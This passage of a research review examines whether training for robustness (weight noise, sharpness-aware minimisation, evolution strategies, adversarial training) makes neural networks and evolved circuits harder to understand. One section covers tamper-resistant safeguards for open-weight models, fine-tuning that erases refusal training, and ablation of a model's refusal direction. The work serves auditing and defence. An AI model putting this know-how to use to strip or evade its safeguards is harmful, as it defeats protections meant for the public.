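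These errors occurred even with noise-free recordings of every neuron, which neuroscientists don't have. The circuits were also tiny, so a standard method can give wrong results even when a circuit has few parts. The sound locators had more essential gates and more false links, but the two tasks also produce different patterns of activity, so the extra gates may not have caused the extra false links.

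### Mechanisms that show only under stress

Doyle and Csete (2011) argue in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior* that robustness hides how things work, and that in both organisms and technology "the most robust and powerful mechanisms are also the most cryptic".

Doyle and Csete's main examples are control systems, which detect and counteract disturbances. They argue that most of the complexity in such systems exists for this purpose and isn't necessary for basic function, so it becomes visible only when conditions are extreme or parts break. When antilock brakes work, for example, the main evidence is that the car doesn't skid. On a dry road, an investigator could disable them and notice no difference.

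They also argue that robust systems have layers, and that the lower layers have to stay hidden for the system to be robust. People can write software without thinking about transistors because the layers in between make the hardware behave predictably. But someone recording the transistors directly might see what looks like noise, with no hint of the reliable digital behaviour that results.

Doyle and Csete use clothing to explain how an investigator could uncover such mechanisms. An outfit for harsh weather has an outer layer against wind and water, a middle layer for warmth and an inner layer for comfort. On a warm, dry day, someone could remove all three without harm. In a storm, losing the outer layer lets in wind and rain, while losing the middle one leaves the wearer cold. Because each layer does a different job and none is a spare copy of another, removing more of them at once would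 not reveal what they do unless the investigator also changed the weather.

This is a good reason to distrust a finding of "no effect" that comes only from ordinary conditions. But Doyle and Csete rely on control theory and illustrations, and do not measure how hard robust systems are to understand. Their clothing example suggests that robust systems can be easy to understand once an investigator knows which conditions to test, because each garment has a distinct role. Their claim is also compatible with the results from Bohm and colleagues, because Doyle and Csete mostly discuss systems that correct for disturbances as they operate, which takes extra machinery, while the evolved brains faced inherited mutations.

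### Circuits evolved on real chips

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved electronic circuits on physical chips instead of in a simulation. The chips contained cells that software could rewire. Evolution could therefore exploit any physical property of the chip, including those that engineers normally design around.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a population of 50 circuit designs for 5,000 generations on a 10-by-10 corner of cells on one chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. It had no clock or outside timing components, although even the 10 kHz tone had a period about 20,000 times as long as a cell's response time. The best circuit appeared to distinguish the tones perfectly.

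To find the cells that mattered, Thompson held each one in turn at a constant value and left it fixed if performance did not suffer. This procedure, which also reduces the duplicated motion detector to four gates, left 32 working cells but was not entirely reliable. The automatic test could not detect the damage from fixing certain cells individually, but fixing them all together noticeably harmed performance. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the errors.

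Some of the 32 cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, but holding them constant still made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. Later analysis indicated that they adjusted the delays of signals passing close by, but it could not fully explain how the circuit measured time. The circuit's cells were inactive while the input was high, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input fell, the output reflected how long the input had been high. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this behaviour.

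The circuit had few parts, so their number doesn't explain why it was hard to understand. Thompson suggested that a tendency to evolve tolerance of mutations may have kept the working part of the circuit small, since mutations in unused cells do no harm. If so, robustness to mutation reduced the number of parts without making the circuit easy to understand.

Thompson's evolved circuit was less robust to physical conditions. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although another member of the population worked almost perfectly there. Thompson therefore proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

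Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, tried a version of this with four chips. Silva and Floriano (2009) describe the experiment in a student report, *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*. The chips differed in manufacturer, temperature and power supply, among other things, and each design's fitness was its lowest score on any of the four. The resulting circuit worked on all four chips. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change in its output and still worked when cooled to −50°C, although it took a few cycles to respond to a new tone.

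This circuit was much easier to analyse. A widely used simulator reproduced its behaviour without fine-tuning by treating it as ordinary digital logic. Its core was an oscillator of only three cells. Depending on the input, the oscillator could switch an odd number of times and end up in the opposite state, or an even number of times and return to its original state. The other cells delayed the signal fed back into the core and corrected the output when it alternated instead of staying constant. Silva and Floriano nevertheless conclude that nobody yet fully understands the circuit's behaviour.

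Selection for robustness probably helped make the circuit easier to understand. A design that relied on one chip's physical quirks would have scored badly on another, whereas all four chips shared the digital behaviour their makers intended, which engineers know how to analyse. But Thompson and Layzell also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which the evolving designs could use or ignore. The 1996 circuit had no clock, and how it measured time is the part that remains unexplained, so the clock could account for much of the difference. Researchers could evolve several circuits with the same clock on a single chip and check whether the simulator could reproduce them, which would help separate the clock's effect from that of selection for robustness.

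## Does training that tolerates changed weights make networks more complex?

A neural network's weights are its closest equivalent to a genome. They determine what the network does, and random changes to them can break it, as mutations can break an evolved circuit. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), a paper on training by random variation, calls the list of weights a genotype. If selection for mutational robustness makes circuits more complex, networks trained to tolerate changed weights seem the most likely to show a similar effect.

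### Where weights differ from genes

Training differs from evolution in several ways that limit the comparison. Engineers normally fix the number of weights before training starts, and training has no counterpart of gene duplication, so a network can't gain parts as the motion detectors did. It can only use more or fewer of its existing parts, as the parity circuits did. Training also doesn't usually penalise a network for the number of weights it uses. Many engineers apply weight decay, which shrinks weights, but it penalises one large weight more than several small ones that add up to the same value. Gradient training has no competing lineages, so fragility is not a direct disadvantage unless the training objective includes some kind of damage.

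The damage also differs, because a mutation changes only a few bytes of the genome, whereas most training methods that reward tolerance shift every weight slightly at the same time. A spare copy may be useless against these shifts, because its weights shift too.

Suppose a network has to multiply its input by 4. It can use one hidden unit, with a weight of 2 going in and a weight of 2 coming out, or four parallel units whose weights are all 1. If the input is 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every weight, the variance of the output is 0.0801 with one unit and 0.0804 with four, so the extra units don't reduce it. If the standard deviation of the noise is instead 10 per cent of each weight's size, the variance is 0.32 with one unit and 0.08 with four, because smaller weights receive less noise and their separate errors partly cancel. Training a network to tolerate changed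 weights can therefore favour spreading a function over more parts, but only for some kinds of noise.

### Three ways to reward tolerance

The simplest method adds fresh random noise to the weights at each training step and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the network's error on its training data. If the noise has standard deviation σ and is small, the average loss under noise is roughly

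L(θ) + (σ²/2) × (total curvature at θ),

where θ stands for all the weights. The total curvature adds up how sharply the loss bends upwards as each weight moves. Training can lower this average by finding weights that fit the data better or by moving to a flatter region, where the same noise does less harm.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) prepares for the worst small change instead of a random one. It looks for weights that solve

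min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ],

where ε is a change to the weights and ρ limits its total length. Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so each update approximates it in two steps:

ε̂ = ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

θ ← θ − γ · ∇L(θ + ε̂).

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and γ is the step size. SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ uphill and calculates the gradient there. It then uses that gradient to update the original weights. In the earlier one-weight example, ordinary training moved the weight from 1 to 1.8. With ρ = 0.1, SAM calculates the gradient at 0.9, where the loss is slightly steeper, and moves the weight from 1 to 1.84.

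Flatness matters when several settings of the weights fit the data equally well. For example, a network can multiply by 4 using two weights of 2 in a row, or a weight of 4 followed by a weight of 1. A weight change of total length 0.1 can shift the first network's output by about 0.29 and the second's by about 0.41, so training with SAM favors the first. The same change can also shift the output of a version with four parallel units by about 0.29, so SAM does not favor spreading the multiplication across units.

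Evolution strategies, the third method, need no gradient calculation. They try to raise the average score of a cloud of noisy copies. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write this smoothed objective as

F_σ(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ],

where F is the score, ε is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and E is the average over all such lists. At each step the computer makes N noisy copies of the network, scores them, and converts each score into a number zᵢ that gives its distance from the group's average in standard deviations. It then updates the weights by

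θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σ zᵢεᵢ,

where α sets the step size. If one copy scores above average and another below it, the network moves towards the first copy's noise and away from the second's.

### Are the resulting networks more robust?

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) argued that evolution strategies select for robust networks, and cited survival of the flattest as a related effect. In most evolutionary algorithms robustness is a by-product, but evolution strategies reward it directly, because they score the whole cloud and can't shrink it. The paper demonstrated this on a simple landscape with two variables, where a ring of high fitness surrounds a hole of zero fitness. When the cloud was wide, the method placed its centre in the hole, because much of the cloud then lay on the ring.

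They also compared 30 networks, each with about 167,000 weights, that made a simulated humanoid walk. Ten came from evolution strategies, ten from TRPO, a gradient-based method, and ten from a genetic algorithm, which mutates individual networks and keeps the best. All scored about 6,000. The researchers made 1,000 copies of each network with noise added to the weights, then divided the median copy's score by the original's. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, the networks from evolution strategies kept significantly more of their score than the others.

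The test used the noise that the evolution strategies had trained with, which gave them an advantage. But the genetic algorithm's networks were more fragile even under noise about a ninth as large, the level they had evolved with. TRPO's networks were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO adds no noise to the weights. Mutation and selection therefore don't guarantee robustness to mutation, at least over a thousand generations at a low mutation rate.

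*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that as the number of weights grows, the steps of evolution strategies become nearly identical to those of finite differences, a standard way to estimate a gradient by making trial changes. This weakens the claim that the smoothed objective sets evolution strategies apart from finite differences in large networks, but it doesn't affect the robustness that Lehman and colleagues measured.

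More recently, *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage on a wider range of tasks. The researchers trained networks on sequences of changing tasks, such as balancing a pole or navigating a room. They then shifted each layer's weights in random directions and measured how large the shift had to be, as a fraction of the length of the layer's weight vector, before half of the altered networks failed. In every setting tested, networks trained with evolution strategies tolerated larger shifts than networks trained with PPO, a common gradient-based method. PPO's networks were just as fragile when their weights were shifted in the directions PPO itself had moved them, so testing in random directions had not put them at a disadvantage.

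Unlike Lehman and colleagues, Nisioti and colleagues found that the genetic algorithm's networks were typically more robust than the gradient-trained ones. This may be because Nisioti and colleagues tested the average of the genetic algorithm's population, whereas Lehman and colleagues tested individuals. Both studies found that evolution strategies produced the most robust networks.

### Do language models become more robust too?

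*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that evolution strategies can fine-tune every weight of a language model with only 30 noisy copies per step. Researchers had long considered the method impractical for networks with billions of weights. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for the best gradient-based method. Qiu and colleagues also write that the resulting models are more robust to changed weights, but they cite Lehman and colleagues for this and do not measure it.

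Later measurements suggest the opposite. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. At several points in each 500-step run, they made 300 copies of the model at each of nine levels of noise added to the weights. Before training, the noise hardly changed the average score. After 100 steps it clearly lowered the score, and after 500 steps it lowered it more. By then, copies in the Sudoku run with the amount of noise used in training scored several standard deviations below the model without noise. For much of training, every noisy copy was worse than the model it was copied from, yet that model kept improving.

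Training can still make progress because the update compares the copies only with one another. Even if all 30 score below the parent, the better ones still indicate a useful direction. Dailey and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which curvature is the same everywhere. Noise then lowers the score equally everywhere, so the smoothed objective has the same uphill direction as the ordinary one and nothing pulls the network towards flatter regions. Curvature varies in real networks, but any pull towards flatness was too weak to stop these models from becoming more sensitive.

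This doesn't show that evolution strategies produce fragile language models. A model that solves few puzzles has less performance to lose to noise, so some growth in sensitivity is natural as it learns. A fair test would compare the model with a gradient-trained one that reaches the same score, which Dailey and colleagues don't do. Still, we can't assume that large language models share the robustness found in small control networks just because the training method is the same.

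Engineers can also train for tolerance more directly. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) reports that its agents were generally more robust to several kinds of change than agents trained with other methods. But on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, every method's success rate fell to single digits when the researchers reduced the precision of the weights to only four bits each.

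### Flatter networks can use fewer directions

The best evidence on structure comes from SAM, and it suggests simpler networks. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) measured feature rank, which they define as the number of independent directions needed to account for 99 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations. For example, two units whose activations always stay in the same proportion count as one direction.

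Their simplest network had 100 hidden units and learned to imitate one with three. SAM reduced its feature rank, measured with a stricter threshold of 99.99 per cent, from 19 to 4. At the strongest SAM setting, only 10 of the 100 units responded to any training example.

The network used ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. To a first approximation, SAM minimises L(θ) + ρ‖∇L(θ)‖, the loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that each update then contains a term that lowers the input of every active unit in proportion to its activity. The rest of the update can push the input back up if the network needs that unit to fit the data. Otherwise, the input can sink below zero, which switches the unit off. When the input is well below zero, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect the output, so there are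 fewer places in the network where a change does harm. The parity circuits also became more robust by using fewer of their available parts.

Larger networks showed the same tendency, but less uniformly. In an 18-layer image classifier called a ResNet, strong SAM left 77 per cent of the units in the last block active, compared with 100 per cent under standard training. Among published image models trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, SAM lowered feature rank by 3 to 47 per cent in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the other, the rank rose from 301 to 477. In a model that matched pictures with captions, the rank fell although the number of active units did not, so switching off units explains only some of SAM's effect on rank. The reduction in that model came mainly from attention layers, which move information between parts of the input.

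It is fairly well established that SAM lowers feature rank, but a network with low feature rank isn't necessarily easy to understand. It may represent fewer features, or it may represent the same number in fewer directions. The second would mean more superposition and interference, which would make individual features harder to separate. Measuring feature rank doesn't show which has happened. It also doesn't count the connections that carry out a behaviour, and a single direction can depend on thousands of weights.

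There is indirect evidence that such networks also need less detail in their weights. Lehman and colleagues suggested that a network that tolerates small changes might need fewer bits per weight, but they did not test this. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Na, Mehta and Strubell in which models trained with SAM were easier to compress, both by removing weights and by storing them less precisely.

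Training with evolution strategies shows less sign of changing the number of working parts. Nisioti and colleagues tracked dormant units, whose activity is close to zero for every input. The share of dormant units kept rising in networks trained with PPO as tasks changed, but in the more robust networks from evolution strategies it stayed roughly constant, at a level that depended on the task. This measure doesn't show whether the active units backed one another up.

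### Large changes with small effects

In language models, evolution strategies produce weight changes that look much more complex than those from gradient training. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in a row, using either evolution strategies or GRPO, a common gradient-based method. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 110 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did.

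By two measures, training with weight noise through evolution strategies also made a far more complicated change to the model than GRPO did. GRPO left about 88 per cent of the weights almost unchanged, compared with only 2 to 4 per cent for evolution strategies. Hoy and colleagues also measured stable rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a table of weights changed. It was about 1,100 for evolution strategies and between 60 and 103 for GRPO.

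Most of that change was a random walk. Each update averages only 30 samples of noise, so it contains a large random remainder, and the remainders build up in directions that hardly affect the score. If the score depended on nothing at all, T updates to d weights would produce an average squared distance of

α²Td/N.

With the experiment's settings, this gives a distance of 86.6 after the first task and 173.2 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all the movement is what noise alone would produce. Dailey and colleagues estimate that their larger model moved about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one.

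Ba and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion with a different method. When they kept only the larger weight changes from evolution strategies, the model still performed the task well, so the part of the change that mattered was much smaller than the total. Complexity therefore needs a stated measure, because the same model changed enormously by the number of weights altered but only modestly by the number of changes the task required.

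The irrelevant changes still make the model harder to audit. GRPO leaves most weights unchanged, so an auditor could rule those out immediately by comparing the weights before and after training. Evolution strategies change nearly every weight, so the auditor first has to find the changes that matter. Ba and colleagues' method suggests that this is possible, but it adds a step and could miss a small change that affects some other behaviour.

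The random movement may also harm abilities outside the task. Hoy and colleagues found that accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by 3.7 percentage points over the four tasks with evolution strategies and rose by 0.8 points with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also links the large, dense changes to lost abilities. Ba and colleagues instead attribute earlier reports of forgetting mostly to overfitting on small training sets. In their tests, models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings.

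### Nobody has measured the circuits

No study appears to have compared circuit size in otherwise similar networks trained with and without weight noise, SAM, evolution strategies or quantisation-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the network works at low precision. Feature rank, the number of active units and the rank of a weight change are easier to measure than circuits, but none shows how many parts carry out a behaviour at a given faithfulness.

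The closest available count is for networks trained with noisy inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) listed every possible circuit in small networks trained to act as logic gates, and the interpretations that fit each one. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits per network from 52.3 to 28.6. But the average number of interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, and the total number of interpretations more than doubled. An investigator would therefore have fewer candidate circuits to consider but more uncertainty about what each one does. This shows that the two kinds of complexity can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't settle whether tolerating changed weights makes networks more complex, because the noise was on inputs and the study counted circuits instead of measuring their size.

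Another experiment suggests how much limiting connections could affect circuit size. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models whose training forced most weights to be zero. At the same loss, their circuits for specific tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models. Ordinary models evidently use many more connections than they need when nothing limits the number. Adding weight noise to their training might make their circuits smaller or even larger. The circuits have plenty of room to shrink, but noise proportional to each weight's size could favor networks that keep many small connections.

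This kind of sparsity also makes models extremely inefficient to train and run, according to the same study, which predicts that they will never match the most capable models. Training for tolerance of weight changes requires less extra computation, since SAM needs only about two gradient calculations per step instead of one. If it shrank circuits even slightly, it could be a practical aid to auditing.

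### Safeguards that must survive editing

Some developers want one particular behaviour to survive changes to the weights. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model on new data, and this can erase its training to refuse harmful requests. Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this by simulating further fine-tuning and adjusting the weights so that the safeguard remains afterwards. It resembles SAM, but simulates a whole run of hostile fine-tuning instead of taking one small step that increases the loss.

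*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents a method of this kind for restricting knowledge useful in building weapons and for making models refuse harmful requests. Its authors describe it as the first to stay robust under their rigorous tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy analysis of models with published weights, called built-in safeguards promising but still early-stage and technically demanding. Passing tests like those in the 2024 paper doesn't show how a safeguard survives fine-tuning. It could be spread over so many weights that fine-tuning can't easily remove all of it, or it could sit in a few places that fine-tuning hardly changes.

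Research on latent adversarial training gives some evidence about where in a network a hardened safeguard is located. In this method, engineers disturb the activations partway through the network in a way that makes the model misbehave, and train the model to behave well anyway. The disturbance does not change the input or the weights, but the method is still relevant to changed weights because changing an early layer's weights changes the activations that later layers receive.

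In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected this training to spread refusal over more directions. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. One had only its original safety training, one was also trained with disturbances to its embeddings (the numbers that represent the input words), and one with disturbances at its fourth layer. They recorded how activations differed between 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and calculated how much of the variation lay along the strongest directions. They also removed the main refusal direction from each model and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

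| Training | Variation along the strongest direction | Variation along the two strongest | Requests still refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 49% | 54% | 20% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 44% | 49% | 38% |
| Disturbed fourth layer (latent adversarial training) | 54% | 74% | 17% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated the difference in two directions, contrary to what Abbas and colleagues expected. Training with disturbed embeddings spread it out slightly. The model with the most dispersed difference also kept the most refusals after ablation, as one would expect if a dispersed safeguard is harder to remove. But the gap between 17 and 20 per cent is small enough to be chance, so the table gives no clear evidence that latent adversarial training made refusal easier to remove than in the original model.

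The study covers three models, one of each kind, all derived from the same original. Its measurements capture any difference between harmful and harmless requests, such as subject matter, not only the difference that leads to refusal. The results are therefore weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that training for robustness does not always spread a safeguard out.

It is not yet known whether tamper-resistant training concentrates safeguards in the same way. The answer matters for both auditing and security, because a safeguard that lies mostly in two directions is easier to monitor than one spread over dozens, but damage to those directions is more serious. An auditor would need to monitor both directions. Most of the increase from 54 to 74 per cent came from the second direction, whose share rose from about 5 to 20 per cent, so checking only the strongest direction would have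 missed most of the change.

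## What does training against altered inputs do to a network's features?

Adversarial training has the same structure as sharpness-aware minimisation, except that the worst-case change is to the input instead of the weights. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the input, Δ is the set of changes that the engineers allow, and E is the average over the training data. Here too, the computer only approximates the worst change. It takes several steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, returning to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Engineers call this attack projected gradient descent.

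Adversarial training can change which features a network represents and how tightly it packs them together, and both affect how hard the network is to understand. Adding duplicate units does not protect against altered inputs, because a duplicate receives the same altered input as the original and makes the same mistake.

### How attacks exploit interference

Superposition offers one explanation of why small changes can fool a network. Suppose that a network represents "grass" along the direction (1, 0) and "cat" along the direction (0.6, 0.8). These directions overlap by 0.6, so the network's reading for "cat" is

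c + 0.6g,

where c and g are the strengths of cat and grass in the picture. The network answers "cat" if the reading is above 0.5. A picture with c = 0.45 and no grass falls just short. Adding grass at a strength of 0.1 raises the reading to 0.51, and the answer changes to "cat" although the picture contains no more cat than before. If the two directions were perpendicular, grass could not affect the reading at all.

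A network becomes easier to attack as more features share the same space. If it packs 100 features of equal length into 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all 100, including itself, add up to at least 100/20, or 5, on average. An attacker who spreads a small change over all the inputs can move a typical reading at least √5, or about 2.2, times as far as in a network without superposition. Ordinary inputs seldom cause such errors, because few features are present at once.

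Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether real attacks work this way. They trained small linear networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, after squeezing the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. For such a network, the most effective small change for turning class A into class B is proportional to

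Wᵀ(b − a),

where W is the table of weights that turns inputs into activations, and a and b are the directions for the two classes. Each input therefore changes according to how much its own direction overlaps with b − a, even if it is evidence for some third class.

Projected gradient descent found attacks that pointed close to the direction the formula predicts, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, 76 per cent of answers stayed correct under attack when there were four classes, and 11 per cent when there were eight. Networks with five dimensions did better at the same ratios of classes to dimensions (87 and 34 per cent), so width also helped.

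The arrangement of the features also matters. Suppose two classes have perpendicular directions in a plane. If a third class's direction lies halfway between them, the best attack from the first class to the second doesn't change the third class's inputs. If the third direction is at 45 degrees to the first, on the side away from the second, the attack changes the third class's inputs more than those of the first two classes. Both arrangements have three features in two dimensions, so counting features per dimension can't distinguish them.

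In image classifiers, interference explained the effects of attacks well only when the layer representing the classes had few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the two involved. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but networks can also be vulnerable for other reasons.

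Networks trained with SAM have low feature rank, which could mean either that they have fewer features or that they fit the same number into fewer directions. In an experiment that bears on this question, Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay in a CIFAR-10 network without narrowing any layer. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The network still had to distinguish ten classes, so in this case lower rank probably meant that features were packed more tightly.

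### Features that don't survive an attack

An older explanation of these attacks concerns which features a network uses, not how it packs them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted to average 0. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs but fails this test.

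To show that such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. But a new network trained only on these photographs classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and about 10 per cent for guessing. Slight traces of visible features could have contributed to this score. In a stricter version, the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class, and the new network still scored 43.7 per cent.

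Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on such patterns, which may be why robust networks often look more understandable. Tsipras and colleagues observed that robust networks' gradients, which show how each pixel affects the answer, look more meaningful to people. Engstrom and colleagues later found the same of the networks' internal representations, with units that correspond to recognisable concepts. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation of it can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the network does.

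### Do robust networks hold fewer features?

If attacks exploit interference, adversarial training might reduce superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reported early evidence of a link between superposition and vulnerability to attacks, which it credits to Chris Olah and Catherine Olsson. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link in both directions.

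Their toy network receives 100 numbers, each representing one feature, compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct all 100. It computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x is the input, h the hidden activations, x′ the reconstruction and b a list of adjustable offsets. The researchers measured superposition by adding up the squares of all the weights in W and dividing by 20. A feature that the network represents has a direction of length about 1, and a feature that it ignores has a length near 0, so this gives the approximate number of features per dimension.

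Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, varying how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. Networks trained on rarer features represented more of them, and their error grew more when the researchers altered their inputs by up to 10 per cent of the inputs' average length. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 for an attack designed to damage one chosen output as much as possible.

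The relationship is less simple than that figure suggests. Under the more general gradient attack, which the researchers consider their main test, vulnerability also rose with superposition but dipped sharply where networks store features in pairs that point in opposite directions. This arrangement may be safer because strengthening one feature of a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero. The networks' data also differed in how often features appeared, so superposition was not the only thing that varied.

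Adversarial training gives a cleaner comparison because it changes the network but not how often features occur. Gorton and Lewis retrained the networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs for 150,000 steps. The robust networks had fewer features per dimension than standard ones trained on equally rare features. In the pair the researchers examined closely, different features overlapped about half as much on average in the robust network. Robust networks also withstood attacks better than their features per dimension would predict, so their arrangement of features may have improved as well.

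The evidence from image models is less direct, because nobody knows the true list of features. Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, either without attacks or against attacks of one of three sizes, and fitted sparse autoencoders to their activations. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust models' activations more accurately. The researchers take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust model's activations vary along fewer directions, which would let a few dictionary entries reconstruct them well however tightly the model packs its features. Measuring feature rank in the same models would help to distinguish between these explanations.

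An attack with several steps raised the average number of active dictionary entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. However, an attack with a single step left the number almost unchanged, at 128, so not every attack has this effect.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same toy network to find out which features disappear. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones at all four frequencies tested. However, Elimadi chose this range because the effect appeared there, and left out frequencies at which both kinds of network dropped most features or kept them all. The result therefore shows that the effect can happen, but not how general it is.

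Elimadi then built a dataset in which 30 features were strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. At every frequency, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70. At the two lowest frequencies, the standard network kept all 100. The design made the match between weak and dropped features likely. The strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and the attack's size depended on the average length of the whole input. By the stated settings, an attack was roughly five to eight times as large as a weak feature and at most about a quarter as large as a strong one, so it could erase or imitate any weak feature.

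The experiment is good evidence that adversarial training removes features too weak to withstand an attack. In photographs, non-robust features differ from robust ones in more than strength, and Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features can be very useful for classification. It is still unclear whether an adversarially trained image model drops them as cleanly.

### Networks with capacity to spare

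The main evidence against a general reduction comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, who found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a layer's activations and calculated each dictionary entry's share, pᵢ, of the total activity over many inputs. The number of effective features is then

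F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is the entropy of the shares, measured with natural logarithms. If four entries have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70 per cent of the activity and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer. In a layer of two units, these two examples would score 2 and about 1.3.

Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on 100 toy networks whose features they knew, and it had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights. They then trained image classifiers against attacks of increasing strength, using MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For the first two datasets, they also varied the number of classes from two to ten. They compared each robust network with a standard one of the same design.

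| Network | Task | Change in effective features |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks | Two classes of digits or clothing | Up to twice as many |
| Small networks | Ten classes of digits or clothing | Up to 60% fewer, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 units | Digits, any number of classes | Fewer |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | Digits, up to ten classes | More |
| ResNet-18, standard width | CIFAR-10 | Up to 50% fewer in early layers, up to four times as many in deep layers |
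| ResNet-18, quarter width | CIFAR-10 | Little change overall |

According to Bereska and colleagues, adversarial training adds features when the task is easy for a network of that capacity (the abundance regime) and removes them when the task is hard or the network is small (the scarcity regime). Across their experiments, harder tasks shifted the effect towards fewer features and wider networks towards more, and both trends were statistically clear.

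With three classes, mild adversarial training often increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it. Some networks had fewer features for two classes than for three, and the researchers can't explain why. The trend for ResNet-18 is based on four widths. The researchers say their experiments do not establish how superposition and robustness affect each other.

F can also change without any feature appearing or disappearing. In the example with four entries, it fell from 4 to 2.6 only because the activity became less evenly spread. F depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary too, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way. They did so here, so the settings are unlikely to explain the opposite directions in the table.

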